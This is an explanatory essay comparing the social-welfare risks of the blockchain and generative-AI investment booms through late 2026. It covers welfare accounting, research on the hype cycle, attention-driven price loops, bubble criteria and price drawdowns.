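# Blockchain hype and AI hype: how their risks to social welfare compare

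## The two booms, and how to count what society gains and loses

Blockchain and generative artificial intelligence (AI) have each drawn a boom in investment over the past decade. Blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, boomed in 2017 and again in 2021, crashed in 2022, and recovered to new highs in 2025. The AI boom started after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, while Bitcoin was also falling. Sceptics often describe the AI boom as a repeat of the crypto boom. Whether they are right depends on what they compare, because a boom can end in large losses for investors and small ones for everybody else, and the reverse can also happen.

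### What investors were buying

A blockchain is a list of transactions shared by many computers, with no bank or company in charge of it. The computers group new transactions into blocks, and each block includes a short code that depends on the contents of the block before. If someone changes an old entry, that block's code changes too, so the later blocks no longer match and the other computers reject the altered copy. In Bitcoin, which launched in 2009 and is still the largest cryptocurrency, computers compete to add the next block by making enormous numbers of trial calculations, and the winner receives new bitcoins. The electricity this takes is part of the design, because a forger would have to repeat all that work. Ethereum, the second largest, replaced the contest in 2022 with a system that picks who adds the next block from among people who have put down a deposit.

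A token is a tradable digital unit on a blockchain, such as Bitcoin or Ether, the currency of Ethereum. Spending a token requires a private key, a long secret number that only the owner should know. A thief who gets the key can take the tokens permanently. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to hold its price at a fixed level, usually one dollar. A non-fungible token, or NFT, is a unique token that points to a particular item, often a digital picture. Most tokens give their holders no claim on any company's profits.

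Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. It runs on a model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train a language model by having it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and adjusting the numbers after each error. They then train it further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers to make it a usable assistant. Training takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the finished model uses more chip time for every answer. The AI boom therefore requires many data centres, which are buildings full of computers that need a lot of power and cooling. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer of the chips. Investors in the boom buy shares in chipmakers, data-centre operators and model developers, or lend to them. Unlike most tokens, a share is a claim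 on future profits.

### How the booms ran

The first big blockchain boom came in 2017. Start-ups raised money through initial coin offerings (ICOs), selling new tokens to the public to fund projects that often had little more than a website and a plan. Bitcoin reached $19,783 on 17 December 2017. Prices fell sharply in January 2018, and by September cryptocurrencies as a group had lost about 80% of their value.

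Buying picked up again in late 2020. In March 2021 the auction house Christie's sold an NFT of a digital collage for $69 million. In April the token exchange Coinbase listed its shares in New York, and by the end of the first day it was worth almost $86 billion. El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender in September. Bitcoin peaked above $67,000 that November, twelve days before the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, reached its own peak.

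A chain of failures began in May 2022, when the stablecoin TerraUSD lost its tie to the dollar. Celsius, a firm that paid interest on customers' tokens, froze withdrawals in June and went bankrupt in July, the same month as the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital. FTX, one of the largest exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Bitcoin lost more than 60% of its value in that downturn, according to ABC News' *Why is bitcoin plunging?* (2026). American regulators allowed exchange-traded funds to hold Bitcoin from January 2024, and the price set a record of $126,198 on 6 October 2025, almost twice the 2021 peak.

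Bitcoin dropped to about $60,000 in February 2026, climbed above $87,000 in September, and stood at $50,330 on 4 December, after falling 15% in 48 hours. The December fall was triggered by investors' fears that AI breakthroughs could undermine elliptic-curve cryptography, the mathematics that keeps private keys secret, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides as AI threat to encryption worries investors* (2026). The US National Security Agency and several technology companies had just called for stronger encryption, and the AI company Anthropic had announced a discovery with long-term implications for the field. American cyber-defence officials wrote that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as ABC News reported, but traders sold anyway. Some of them moved into tokens whose makers advertise protection against quantum computers, including Zcash, which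 rose by around 30% in a day.

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Investors also put large sums into OpenAI's rivals, and Nvidia's market value passed $1 trillion during the year. After that, more of the money went into buildings and chips. In January 2025 OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. By October 2025 Nvidia's market value had passed $5 trillion. The big technology companies had paid for the early construction with their own cash, but by 2026 they were borrowing heavily for it.

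South Korea's stock market, where two memory-chip makers made up more than half the index, crashed in the summer of 2026. American AI shares followed in October. CNA's *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (2026) attributes the 15 October fall to fears that rising interest rates would hurt AI investment. In the worst week, which ended on 20 November, the Nasdaq lost 10%, its steepest weekly fall since March 2020. Anthropic went public the same week. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) attributes the fall to September's rise in interest rates, the Democrats' midterm victory on a promise of tougher AI rules and slower data-centre building, and turmoil in Nvidia's leadership. Shares had regained some ground by 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), but they fell again on 4 December.

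Interest rates were rising around the time of both downturns. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, was raising them in 2022 when the token lenders failed, and it raised them in September 2026, shortly before the AI sell-off. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce what distant profits are worth today, which hurts assets valued mostly for their future prospects. But the two booms are at different stages. Blockchain has gone through several crashes and two full recoveries. The AI sell-off in America is less than two months old, and nobody knows yet whether the boom has ended or paused, so any figure for its losses is provisional.

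### Hype, bubbles and useful things

Hype means public claims and expectations about a technology that go beyond what the evidence supports at the time. A claim that was hype in 2023 can be an established fact in 2026 if later evidence has confirmed it. A bubble is a price well above an asset's fundamental value, which is what its expected future earnings or uses can justify, leaving aside any hope of reselling it for more. Hype often contributes to a bubble, but either can occur without the other. For example, a laboratory can oversell a discovery that nobody can buy shares in, and a trader can bid up an asset without believing any of the claims about it.

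A useful technology can therefore be overpriced. Suppose a company's future profits are worth $60 a share today, but its shares trade at $100. Even if the product is excellent and its customers are delighted, anyone who buys at $100 overpays by $40.

A real case from the autumn of 2026 looks much like this. Chip shares were tumbling even though demand for AI was booming, chipmakers were posting record profits and technology companies were still investing hundreds of billions of dollars. CNA's *Why are AI stocks tumbling when demand is still booming?* (2026) examined that puzzle. The fall on 4 December followed reports that OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its own target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). That much revenue from paying customers is hard to reconcile with the idea that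 the product is worthless, but share prices depend on the company's plans, and revenue fell short of them. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, had made much the same distinction in October 2025, when he said that AI was real but that some of the money going into it would be wasted.

Telling a bubble from a high but reasonable price is difficult because nobody can observe expected earnings directly. A later fall in price doesn't prove there was a bubble, since sensible expectations sometimes turn out wrong. In November 2026, researchers at London Business School and Cambridge University used language models to analyse about 486,000 market-related articles from *The Economist*, going back to 1843, and put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at roughly 97%. That figure is not decisive, because the analysis has overstated the risk of a crash. On average it implied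 a 20% chance of a major crash within six months of a reported bubble, but historically a crash followed 5.7% of the time.

### Adding up gains and losses

Social welfare is the sum of gains and losses to everyone affected, investors or not. For a boom, the sum looks like this:

Net welfare = benefits to users + residual value − resources used − disruption from the bust − harm to third parties

Benefits to users are what a technology is worth to the people who use it, less the time and trouble of using it. What they pay the seller does not reduce the total, because the seller receives it. Residual value is whatever useful assets, skills and knowledge remain after the boom ends, such as buildings, power lines or trained engineers. Resources used are the labour, electricity, chips and materials that went into the boom, valued at what they could have earned elsewhere. Disruption is the further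 damage a crash does, such as when sound companies lose access to credit or workers spend months without a job. Harm to third parties, which economists call a negative externality, falls on people or companies outside the transactions, such as a neighbour who puts up with the noise of a data centre or, arguably, a bank that must replace its encryption sooner because of progress in AI.

Money that changes hands is a transfer, and it does not count as a gain or loss to society as a whole. If a thief takes $1,000 from a saver, the saver is $1,000 poorer and the thief $1,000 richer. A real loss uses up resources without producing matching value, which leaves society poorer.

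This makes most headline figures a poor guide to social cost. When Bitcoin fell on 4 December, the crypto market as a whole lost another $100 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, and a drop in price does not itself destroy equipment or waste anyone's work. Someone who sold in October 2025 has the money that a later buyer lost. The fall may still reflect a real loss if the encryption does prove weak and the tokens become less useful or need expensive repairs. In that case, the social cost is the lost use and the repairs, and adding the $100 billion would count the same damage twice.

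Growth figures mislead in the opposite direction. NPR reported that AI investment helped the American economy grow at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026. National accounts count a new data centre as output in the year it is built, even if nobody ends up needing it. For social welfare, the same spending is a cost, and society gains only if later benefits exceed it. The cost to society is less than the amount spent if the builders would otherwise have had no work, because their labour then costs society less than their wages.

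An invented example shows how much investors' losses can differ from society's. A promoter sells a fake token to investors for $100,000, spends $20,000 of it on programmers, servers and advertising, and keeps $80,000. An honest company spends $100,000 of its investors' money on a small data centre. Demand is lower than expected, and over its life the data centre provides services worth $30,000, and customers pay that full amount.

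| | Fake token | Honest data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | −$100,000 | −$70,000 |
| Promoter | +$80,000 | none |
| Society as a whole | −$20,000 | −$70,000 |

The fraud did more damage to its investors, but the data centre did three and a half times as much damage to society. Society lost only the $20,000 worth of time and equipment that the programmers used to build the fake token, which could have gone into something useful. The data centre used $100,000 worth of concrete, chips and power and produced less than a third of that in value. A boom full of fraud can therefore waste less than a boom full of honest optimists.

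Society can also gain when investors lose money. Suppose the data centre's services are worth $110,000 to its customers, but competition pushes the price down to $30,000. The investors still lose $70,000, but the customers gain $80,000, so society comes out $10,000 ahead. Whether overbuilding AI benefits society in this way depends on how much value users get beyond what they pay.

Theft still causes real losses that the example leaves out, including police work, court cases and honest projects that can no longer raise money because buyers have grown wary. The example also treats every dollar as equal, which few people believe. A loss of $10,000 halves the wealth of a household with $20,000, while a gain of $10,000 adds 1% to the wealth of a promoter with $1 million. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that equal percentage changes matter equally.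 On that assumption, the household loses about seventy times as much well-being as the promoter gains. Deception is a further wrong, because the victim never agreed to the gamble that actually took place. The cleanest practice is to leave the dollar total unadjusted and report transfers next to it, noting who lost and whether anyone lied to them.

### The four parts of a risk

The welfare sum works for a boom that is over, but a boom still under way has to be judged by its risk profile, which covers how likely a loss is, how large it would be, who would bear it, and whether it could be reversed.

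Expected loss is the likelihood of a loss multiplied by its size. A 50% chance of losing $2 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million both come to $1 million on average, but the second is worse if the larger loss would make a bank fail. Likelihood is easier to estimate for tokens, which have crashed several times within a decade, than for AI, where analysts have to rely on other episodes, such as the bust in internet companies that began in 2000. That comparison is open to dispute. Hank Smith, head of investment strategy at the firm Haverford Trust, told NPR that large companies such as Meta and Apple drive the AI trade and are unlikely to go out of business as many internet start-ups did. His point is relevant to the likelihood of a wave of bankruptcies, but much less so to how far share prices could fall.

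Who bears the loss depends on how people came to hold the asset. Most people who own tokens chose to buy them, though some did so on false information. AI shares make up a substantial portion of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, so people also own them through index funds, pensions and retirement accounts, perhaps without ever having thought about AI.

Only some losses can be undone. An investor who bought Bitcoin at the 2021 peak and kept the private key could have sold at a profit in 2025. Celsius customers could not wait for the price to rise again, because the firm held their tokens and had gone bankrupt. The owner of a half-empty data centre may find new tenants, but probably at a lower rent because the chips age. The electricity that miners and data centres have already used cannot be recovered.

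## Public attention and the hype cycle

Neither boom could have raised so much money without public attention. The best-known picture of how attention to a technology rises and falls is the hype cycle, a curve that Jackie Fenn drew in 1995 at the consultancy Gartner. The curve has done poorly in tests. Researchers have better evidence that attention and prices push each other up, but it comes mostly from cryptocurrencies. AI differs from them in an important way, because people don't use a chatbot in the hope that its price will rise.

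### Gartner's curve and the tests of it

Fenn plotted expectations against time. The curve starts at the technology trigger, when a breakthrough or a striking demonstration gets into the news, often before anyone has a product to sell. It climbs to the peak of inflated expectations, where a few successes get publicity and many more projects fail. In the trough of disillusionment, trials disappoint, reporters lose interest and weaker suppliers close. On the slope of enlightenment, the survivors improve their products and customers learn what the technology is good for. On the plateau of productivity, ordinary companies buy it and sales grow. Fenn based the style of these names on *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's seventeenth-century allegory of a journey to salvation, which also ends happily.

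Clients use the chart to decide when to adopt a technology. Gartner tells them that a company willing to take risks might move early, while a more moderate one will want a sound cost-benefit analysis first. If Gartner misplaces a technology on the chart, a client can lose money by adopting at the peak or by passing up a good technology.

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, traced the hype cycle chart to two separate theories. One describes expectations, which rise sharply and then collapse. The other is the technology S-curve, in which performance improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Gartner's line starts by showing expectations and ends by showing performance, so it is hard to say what the vertical axis measures at any given point.

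They then reviewed Gartner's energy and utilities reports from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies, and checked three of them against outside data: tidal power, solar panels, and coal plants that gasify the fuel before burning it. They counted news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure public interest. The comparison led them to criticise Gartner's approach strongly and to call for a mathematical model underneath it. Three technologies from one industry make a small sample, but the criticism of the method doesn't depend on it, since nobody can show that a technology's placement is wrong if the analyst never measured anything.

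In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases, where the model should fit best, and found inconsistencies there too. They suggested keeping the idea of a peak, a disappointment and a recovery, but not necessarily the model itself.

van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared three hypes in detail: phone calls over the internet, gene therapy, and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than older ones. The patterns varied a lot. What helped a field to survive disappointment was the interplay of expectations at different levels, such as hopes for one project and hopes for the field as a whole. If people lose faith in a product but not in the field, the money can move on to the next product. Blockchain behaved like this.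 Buyers who had watched most ICOs fail in 2018 were paying for NFTs three years later.

In 2024, *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies follow the hype cycle from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Many others become widely used without those swings. Of the technologies that do fall into the trough, about six in ten never recover, so even if AI or blockchain is in the trough, we can't conclude that it will recover.

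*Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) reported that Gartner's August 2016 hype cycle chart placed machine learning, the wider field that includes generative AI, at the peak and blockchain close behind. Despite these similar positions, by the end of 2022 blockchain was in its second crash, while ChatGPT was bringing machine learning far more attention than it had received at its supposed peak. Gartner later listed generative AI separately, placing it at the peak in 2023 and in the trough by 2025, although the number of weekly ChatGPT users doubled that year.

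Even where the hype cycle's shape does appear, it is weak evidence about the technology. In *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 simulation study, expectations, media attention and technical progress feed into one another, and preliminary runs produce an overshoot like the one in Gartner's cycle. Tomoya Akiyama, Yin Long and Yoshikuni Yoshida found in the same year that social dynamics alone can generate the cycle, with no improvement in the technology. If the same curve can arise with or without technical progress, an investor cannot use it to tell a maturing technology from a stagnant one that has come back into fashion.

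### How promises recruit money and allies

Sociologists study the effects of expectations, which is more useful than studying the shape of the hype curve. In the 1990s, Harro van Lente described how expectations influence the development of a technology. A researcher promises that a technology will do something, and funders and companies turn the promise into requirements, such as a speed to reach by a certain year. Engineers then have a target, a budget and colleagues working on the same thing. Rivals see the investment and join because staying out looks riskier. If the engineers hit the target, the next promise is easier to believe, but if they miss, the promoters have to explain themselves and lose some of their funding.

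A promise can partly create its own evidence. The standard example is Moore's law, the engineer Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady pace. Chipmakers planned their research around the forecast because they assumed their competitors were doing so, and their efforts kept it roughly true for decades. Physical laws still limited what they could achieve, however much money the forecast attracted.

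Investors who believe that larger AI models will be better pay for the chips needed to build them, but the larger models may still turn out no better. In contrast, the promise that a token's price will rise can come true just because enough people believe it and buy, without anyone building anything. That promise is therefore much easier to fulfil for a while, but nothing is left when people stop believing it.

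Some AI promises are also hard to check. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined future date. Such promises can attract money and attention for years because they set no date by which they will plainly have failed. "Blockchain will replace the banks" and "AI will cure every disease" were both promises of this kind. The paper also treats artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, as technically infeasible, but that claim looks weaker after another year of progress. The point about dates still holds, though not for everything AI companies promise. OpenAI set a revenue target for 2026, and the shortfall was clear by December.

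*After Hype* (Pollock and Williams, 2026) contrasts the dot-com years, when charismatic founders made whatever claims they liked, with today's business of measuring, ranking and managing hype. That business includes Gartner's chart and the specialists whom technology companies employ to deal with analysts like Gartner's. People who sell advice about hype have little reason to reduce it.

*Ask Me Anything* (2026) traces the hype around ChatGPT across chatbot companies' websites, social media posts and blog entries by prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. The newspaper's reporters interviewed prominent technology figures about what chatbots would do. A reader who saw the same claim on a company's site, on social media and in the newspaper might think it had three independent sources when it had only one.

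### The attention and price loop

When anyone can buy an asset on a phone, attention turns into purchases almost at once. If the price rises, for whatever reason, reporters cover the rise and early buyers tell their friends how much they have made. Some people who had never considered buying then do so. Their purchases push the price up further, which attracts more coverage.

The loop needs a growing number of new buyers, but the pool of potential buyers is finite. Suppose 63 million people could ever be persuaded to buy a token, and the number of new buyers doubles every month, starting from 1 million. After five months, 31 million people have bought. The remaining 32 million buy in the sixth month, leaving nobody to buy in the seventh. New buying falls from its peak to zero, even without bad news.

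Bitcoin miners, the people whose computers add the blocks, keep selling coins because they have electricity bills to pay. In 2021 the network issued them about 900 new bitcoins a day, worth $54 million at $60,000 each. If miners sold them all, buyers had to bring in that much new money every day to keep the price steady. When buyers bring in less, the price slips, news coverage shifts to losses, and some of the people who bought because the price was rising now have a reason to sell.

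Liu and Tsyvinski (2018), in *Risks and Returns of Cryptocurrency*, used Google searches and Twitter posts to measure attention and found that weeks of high attention tended to come before high returns. CXO Advisory, a firm that summarises investment research, reports that after the fifth of weeks with the most Google searches for "Bitcoin", the price rose by an average of 11.2% in the following week, compared with 1.1% after the fifth with the fewest. Returns after the high-search weeks also varied widely. The study's ratio of return to risk implies that they typically landed about 23 percentage points above or below their average.

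Returns also varied with what people searched for. When the share of searches for "Bitcoin hack" was one standard deviation (a typical-sized departure from the average) higher, the next week's return was 2.8% lower. Price rises also led to further rises. *Risks and returns of cryptocurrencies*, the researchers' own summary on VoxEU, reports that a return one standard deviation higher this week went with a return 3.16% higher the week after.

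The measures of value did much worse. The cost of mining and a rough price-to-dividend ratio, which used the number of Bitcoin wallets in place of dividends, predicted almost nothing. In the journal version, Liu and Tsyvinski (2021) still found that attention strongly forecast returns, and that returns moved with the number of people adopting cryptocurrency. This fits the loop, but it could also reflect real value, because a payment network becomes more useful when more people join it. The data in the 2018 paper stop in the year after the first big boom, and some outside event could have caused both the searches and the returns.

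Research from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, suggests that rising crypto prices in turn attract new users. In 2022 Raphael Auer and colleagues there assembled daily figures on downloads and use of crypto exchange apps in 95 countries from 2015 to 2022. New users arrived after the Bitcoin price had risen, and about 40% of them were men under 35. To check that the price was bringing in the users and not the reverse, the researchers looked at two events that moved the price for unrelated reasons: China's crackdown on Bitcoin mining in mid-2021 and unrest in Kazakhstan, another mining centre, in early 2022. In both cases the price change had a significant effect on how many people joined.

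Together, the two studies cover how attention affects price and how price draws in new buyers. Neither measures how much of the influence comes through news reports and how much through friends, or tests whether the effects are as strong now that funds and companies own a large part of the supply. Google searches for Bitcoin peaked in December 2017 and had not returned to that level when the price set its record in October 2025, at more than six times its 2017 high. Public attention seems to have mattered less to the 2025 boom than to the earlier ones.

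### Whether people keep using AI when prices fall

AI shares can go through the same loop, since a rise in Nvidia's share price makes news and attracts buyers. But the people who use AI are mostly outside this loop. A student writing an essay or a company checking invoices gets the same answer from a chatbot whatever happened on the stock market that morning. Most people who buy Bitcoin want its price to rise, so they lose their reason to hold it when the price falls.

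Activity on Coinbase, the American exchange, dropped when token prices fell. Between the last quarter of 2021 and the last quarter of 2022, the number of customers making transactions each month fell from 11.4 million to 8.3 million. Quarterly trading volume fell much further, by 73%, from $547 billion to $145 billion.

The best early test of whether people would keep using ChatGPT when investors lost confidence in AI came on 27 January 2025, when a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors. Nvidia lost 17% of its value in a day, almost $600 billion. OpenAI had reported 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in December, and it reported 400 million in February. American shares fell sharply again in April 2025 after President Trump announced new tariffs, but by October ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to OpenAI.

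The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated that visits to ChatGPT's website fell by about 10% in June 2023, at the start of the American school holidays, while Nvidia's shares were climbing. For AI, then, either use or share prices can rise for months while the other falls.

Revenue is a better sign than user numbers, because most people use ChatGPT for free. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion at the end of 2025 and was about $50 billion a year later. Most of that growth probably came before the autumn falls in share prices, so it can't yet show how customers behave in a long slump.

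A long slump would also test AI's financing. The companies that serve AI's users need high share prices, at least for now, even though the users don't. When share prices are high and lenders are eager, a developer can raise money cheaply, buy chips and offer a good model free or below cost, which draws more users. If money becomes expensive, the developer has to charge more, limit the free version or train fewer models. AI therefore has a loop from prices to use, but it runs through financing and takes quarters or years, while the crypto loop takes weeks. A developer that loses its subsidy still has a product that some customers would buy at full price, though how many is the largest unknown in the comparison.

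### Floridi's five marks of a bubble

In September 2024 the philosopher Luciano Floridi of Yale University published *Why the AI Hype is Another Tech Bubble*. He compared AI with five earlier episodes: the dot-com boom, the telecoms boom of the same years, the Chinese technology shares that crashed in 2015, cryptocurrencies, and the technology shares that soared during the Covid pandemic. He identified five features they shared, found all of them in AI, and predicted that AI would probably follow the same path. The table compares the blockchain and AI booms on each feature as of the end of 2026.

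| Mark | Blockchain | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A disruptive technology at the core | Yes, though trading has been the main use | Yes, with hundreds of millions of regular users |
| Speculation ahead of results | Strong: most tokens carry no claim on profits | Partial: large revenue, but below plan |
| New ways of justifying prices | Yes, including some that rise with the token price itself | Yes, including model size and test scores |
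| Private buyers afraid of missing out | Strong, and central to both early booms | Weaker: much of the exposure comes through funds |
| Rules that lag behind the market | Strong, especially for token sales | Mixed: AI rules lag, but share sales have long had rules |

One new way to justify crypto prices was to cite total value locked, the market value of the tokens that people had deposited in blockchain lending and trading programs. When token prices doubled, so did total value locked, and promoters could then cite it as a reason for prices to go higher. Test scores for AI models, which are also used to justify share prices, don't have this circularity. But they measure what a model can do, and a share's value depends on what customers will pay for that after costs.

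Floridi's assessment of regulation conflates the laws on what AI systems may do with the rules for selling investments. The laws on AI have lagged behind the technology, but a bubble depends more on the investment rules. A company that lists its shares in New York has to publish audited accounts, while most of the projects that sold tokens in 2017 published none.

Floridi's method can't show whether his marks of a bubble predict a crash, because all five of his earlier cases were bubbles by his account. A test would also need to include booms that had the marks and didn't crash. Smartphones were a disruptive technology with wild forecasts, eager private investors and laws that took years to catch up, but nothing like the dot-com bust followed. Floridi's list may describe most new technologies that people get excited about.

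The prediction that a bubble "will burst" can also mean different things. Floridi counts cryptocurrency as one bubble that began in 2011, but Bitcoin recovered from every crash before the latest one. If AI followed that pattern, people who bought at the peak could recover their losses by waiting, provided they hadn't borrowed to invest, but they would lose everything if it followed the weaker dot-com companies.

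Peter Oppenheimer of the bank Goldman Sachs took a different view from Floridi, according to DirectIndustry's *Is Generative AI Just Another Tech Bubble?* (2024). He compared AI to earlier foundational technologies, from eighteenth-century canals to the telephone, which also attracted heavy investment and press attention. Goldman Sachs sells investments, which is a reason to discount its optimism, but it didn't rule out a crash. Still, Oppenheimer and Floridi both expected the technology to survive a bust. Many canal and railway investors lost their money even though people went on using the canals and railways for a century, an outcome that is easy to overlook when comparing AI with crypto.

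Floridi also argued that useful effects would come slowly. The first electric power stations opened in the 1880s, but factories did not see large productivity gains until the 1910s and 1920s. He expected AI to be faster but still to take "many years, not months". Adoption has been faster than he expected, with OpenAI's revenue up more than tenfold since 2024. In the autumn of 2026, share prices fell in the way he had predicted two years earlier, but from much higher levels.

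Statistical tests have not settled whether AI is in a bubble. Chelikavada and Bennett (2025), in *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, tried to forecast an AI bubble from the dot-com one. They mapped which scientists cited one another from 1994 to 2001 and from 2017 to 2024, added monthly share indices and data on companies going public, and trained machine-learning models to look for the earlier pattern in the later period. Some AI scientists' influence followed the dot-com pattern, but overall the pattern did not appear in the later period. They concluded that AI could be a new kind of bubble or not a bubble at all. This is weak evidence for either side, because citations are only indirectly related to share prices, the test had only one earlier bubble to learn from, and the data end before most of the spending on data centres.

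*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025 and concludes that no single test can show which of the three it is. Estimates of future profits depend on their assumptions. Tests of price patterns can detect explosive growth but can't prove it irrational, and measures of public mood can identify hype but not what a share is worth. The paper proposes judging each layer of the industry separately by adoption, valuation and spending. That seems right, because in the same boom a chatbot start-up with no customers can be overvalued while a chipmaker with record profits is not.

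The technology scholar Jeffrey Funk put AI and blockchain in the same bubble before Floridi did. His 2019 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "What's Behind Technological Hype?", listed them with driverless vehicles, robotics and other technologies. Funk traced the hype back to Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and described how bestsellers, venture capital and a rising stock market reinforced one another. Anyone who avoided both technologies because of the essay would have missed a crypto boom and crash, and the arrival of an AI product with hundreds of millions of users.

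### When alarm moves prices

Frightening claims about a technology can spread through the same channels as hopeful ones. In late February 2026 a small firm, Citrini Research, published an essay about an AI crisis in 2028, written as a memo looking back from that year. In the story, AI replaces well-paid office workers, who stop spending and default on their mortgages. Unemployment passes 10% and the S&P 500 falls by 38%. Millions of people saw the essay on social media, and on Monday 23 February American shares fell.

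The S&P 500 lost about 1%, but news about tariffs was also unsettling investors that day, so the essay wasn't the only cause. The pattern across companies is more informative than the size of the fall. IBM and the software company Datadog, which investors thought AI might undercut, fell, while the supermarket chain Kroger and the bleach maker Clorox rose. Investors were selling companies that a very powerful AI would hurt. They were treating a gloomy story as good evidence of what AI could do, though it was fiction and contained no new measurement. Within days the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal based on economic data. In the sellers' defense, a vivid scenario may draw attention to a risk that prices had ignored, though it can do that whether or not the risk is real.

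In September 2026, AI executives' own call for a slowdown also moved share prices, but this case is harder to interpret. The executives control much of the industry's spending, so their call gave investors information about future chip orders as well as an opinion about danger. An investor could sell chip shares without believing the warning. Interest rates also rose that month, which weighed on the same shares.

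Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, argued in a 2021 essay that critics can spread hype too, which he called "criti-hype". A critic takes a company's claims about its product at face value, then describes the terrible things that would follow if they were true. For example, a company says its software can read and steer people's minds, and a critic warns that it is doing so, though neither has checked whether it works. The warning helps the seller, because investors and customers hear that even critics think the product is powerful. It also draws attention away from duller problems that already exist, such as a system that makes mistakes about people's benefits.

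In December 2017 *Newsweek* reported that Bitcoin mining was on track to consume all of the world's energy by 2020. The forecast assumed that recent growth would continue, as promoters' price forecasts did. Mining does use a lot of electricity, and critics who measured that use had a strong case without this forecast.

Academics also have a stake in attention. In *Will the bubble burst?*, Michalec (2025), who researches hype, admits that pitching ideas, building alliances and repackaging work for new audiences are part of the job. Michalec also describes how promoters escape criticism of a technology by renaming it. For example, smart cities, connected cities and digital twins all involved similar plans to put sensors around a town. Critics who want to be heard have to use the new name too, which helps make it familiar.

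Vinsel's argument concerns the source of a warning's facts, and it doesn't show that the warning is false. Whether warnings of an AI catastrophe are hype depends on evidence about the systems themselves. A warning based on tests by outsiders is better supported than one based on a company's press release, even if the company would welcome both.

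## Price swings and underlying value

Bitcoin and Nvidia have each fallen by about half or more from a record high, Bitcoin's in October 2025 and Nvidia's in October 2026. Prices alone show the size of those falls, but an investor has to estimate future earnings or uses to judge whether the high price or the low one was closer to the asset's fundamental value. The two assets differ most on this point, because Nvidia reports sales and profits every quarter and Bitcoin has neither.

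### Volatility and drawdown

Volatility is how widely an asset's returns vary. Analysts calculate it by multiplying the standard deviation of daily returns by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, which is about 252 for American shares and 365 for tokens.

Suppose a token returns 2%, −1%, 3%, −4% and 0% on five successive days. The average return is zero, and the squared returns add up to 30. Dividing 30 by four, one less than the number of returns, gives 7.5, and the square root of that is the daily volatility, 2.74%. Multiplying by the square root of 365, about 19.1, gives a yearly volatility of 52%. A share with the same five returns would have a yearly volatility of 43%, only because shares trade on fewer days a year.

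The formula uses a square root because independent daily price changes partly cancel out, so the spread only doubles over four times as many days. Liu and Tsyvinski found that cryptocurrency price rises have tended to be followed by further rises. The changes then cancel less, and the formula understates how far prices can move in a year.

Drawdown is the percentage fall from a peak to a later low. The token in the example peaks at $104.01 on the third day and drops to $99.85 on the fourth, a drawdown of 4%. After a fall of d, the gain needed to get back to the peak is 1/(1 − d) − 1. Recovering from a 4% fall requires a gain of 4.2%, from a 50% fall 100%, and from an 80% fall 400%.

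Volatility doesn't distinguish the two booms very well. Bitwise, which sells crypto funds, said in December 2025 that Bitcoin had been less volatile than Nvidia throughout that year. Volatility also gives a poor idea of how bad the worst days can be. A share with a yearly volatility of 50% typically moves about 3% a day, and if its returns followed a bell curve, it would fall 14% in a day about once in 900 years. Nvidia fell 14% on 20 November 2026, less than two years after it fell 17% on the DeepSeek news.

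### How far prices fell

The table compares drawdowns from the internet bust, the 2022 crypto crash and the two recent sell-offs.

| Asset | Peak | Measured to | Fall | Gain needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | March 2000 | October 2002 | 78% | about 350% |
| Bitcoin | November 2021 | November 2022 | 77% | about 330% |
| Ether | November 2021 | June 2022 | 79% | about 380% |
| Cheapest Bored Ape NFT | Spring 2022 | November 2022 | about 86% | about 600% |
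| Bitcoin | October 2025 | 5 December 2026 | 68% | about 210% |
| Nvidia | 6 October 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 47.5% | 90% |
| Nvidia | 6 October 2026 | 4 December 2026 | about 43% | about 75% |
| Nasdaq | 6 October 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 17.9% | 22% |

The size of a measured loss depends heavily on the starting date. Bitcoin lost about 64% over the calendar year 2022, but 77% from its November 2021 peak. NFT losses are harder to measure because each NFT is unique and most rarely sell. The table uses the lowest asking price in the Bored Ape collection, one of the most popular. Owners of obscure NFTs often did worse because nobody would buy them at any price. Monthly NFT trading fell by 97% between January and September 2022.

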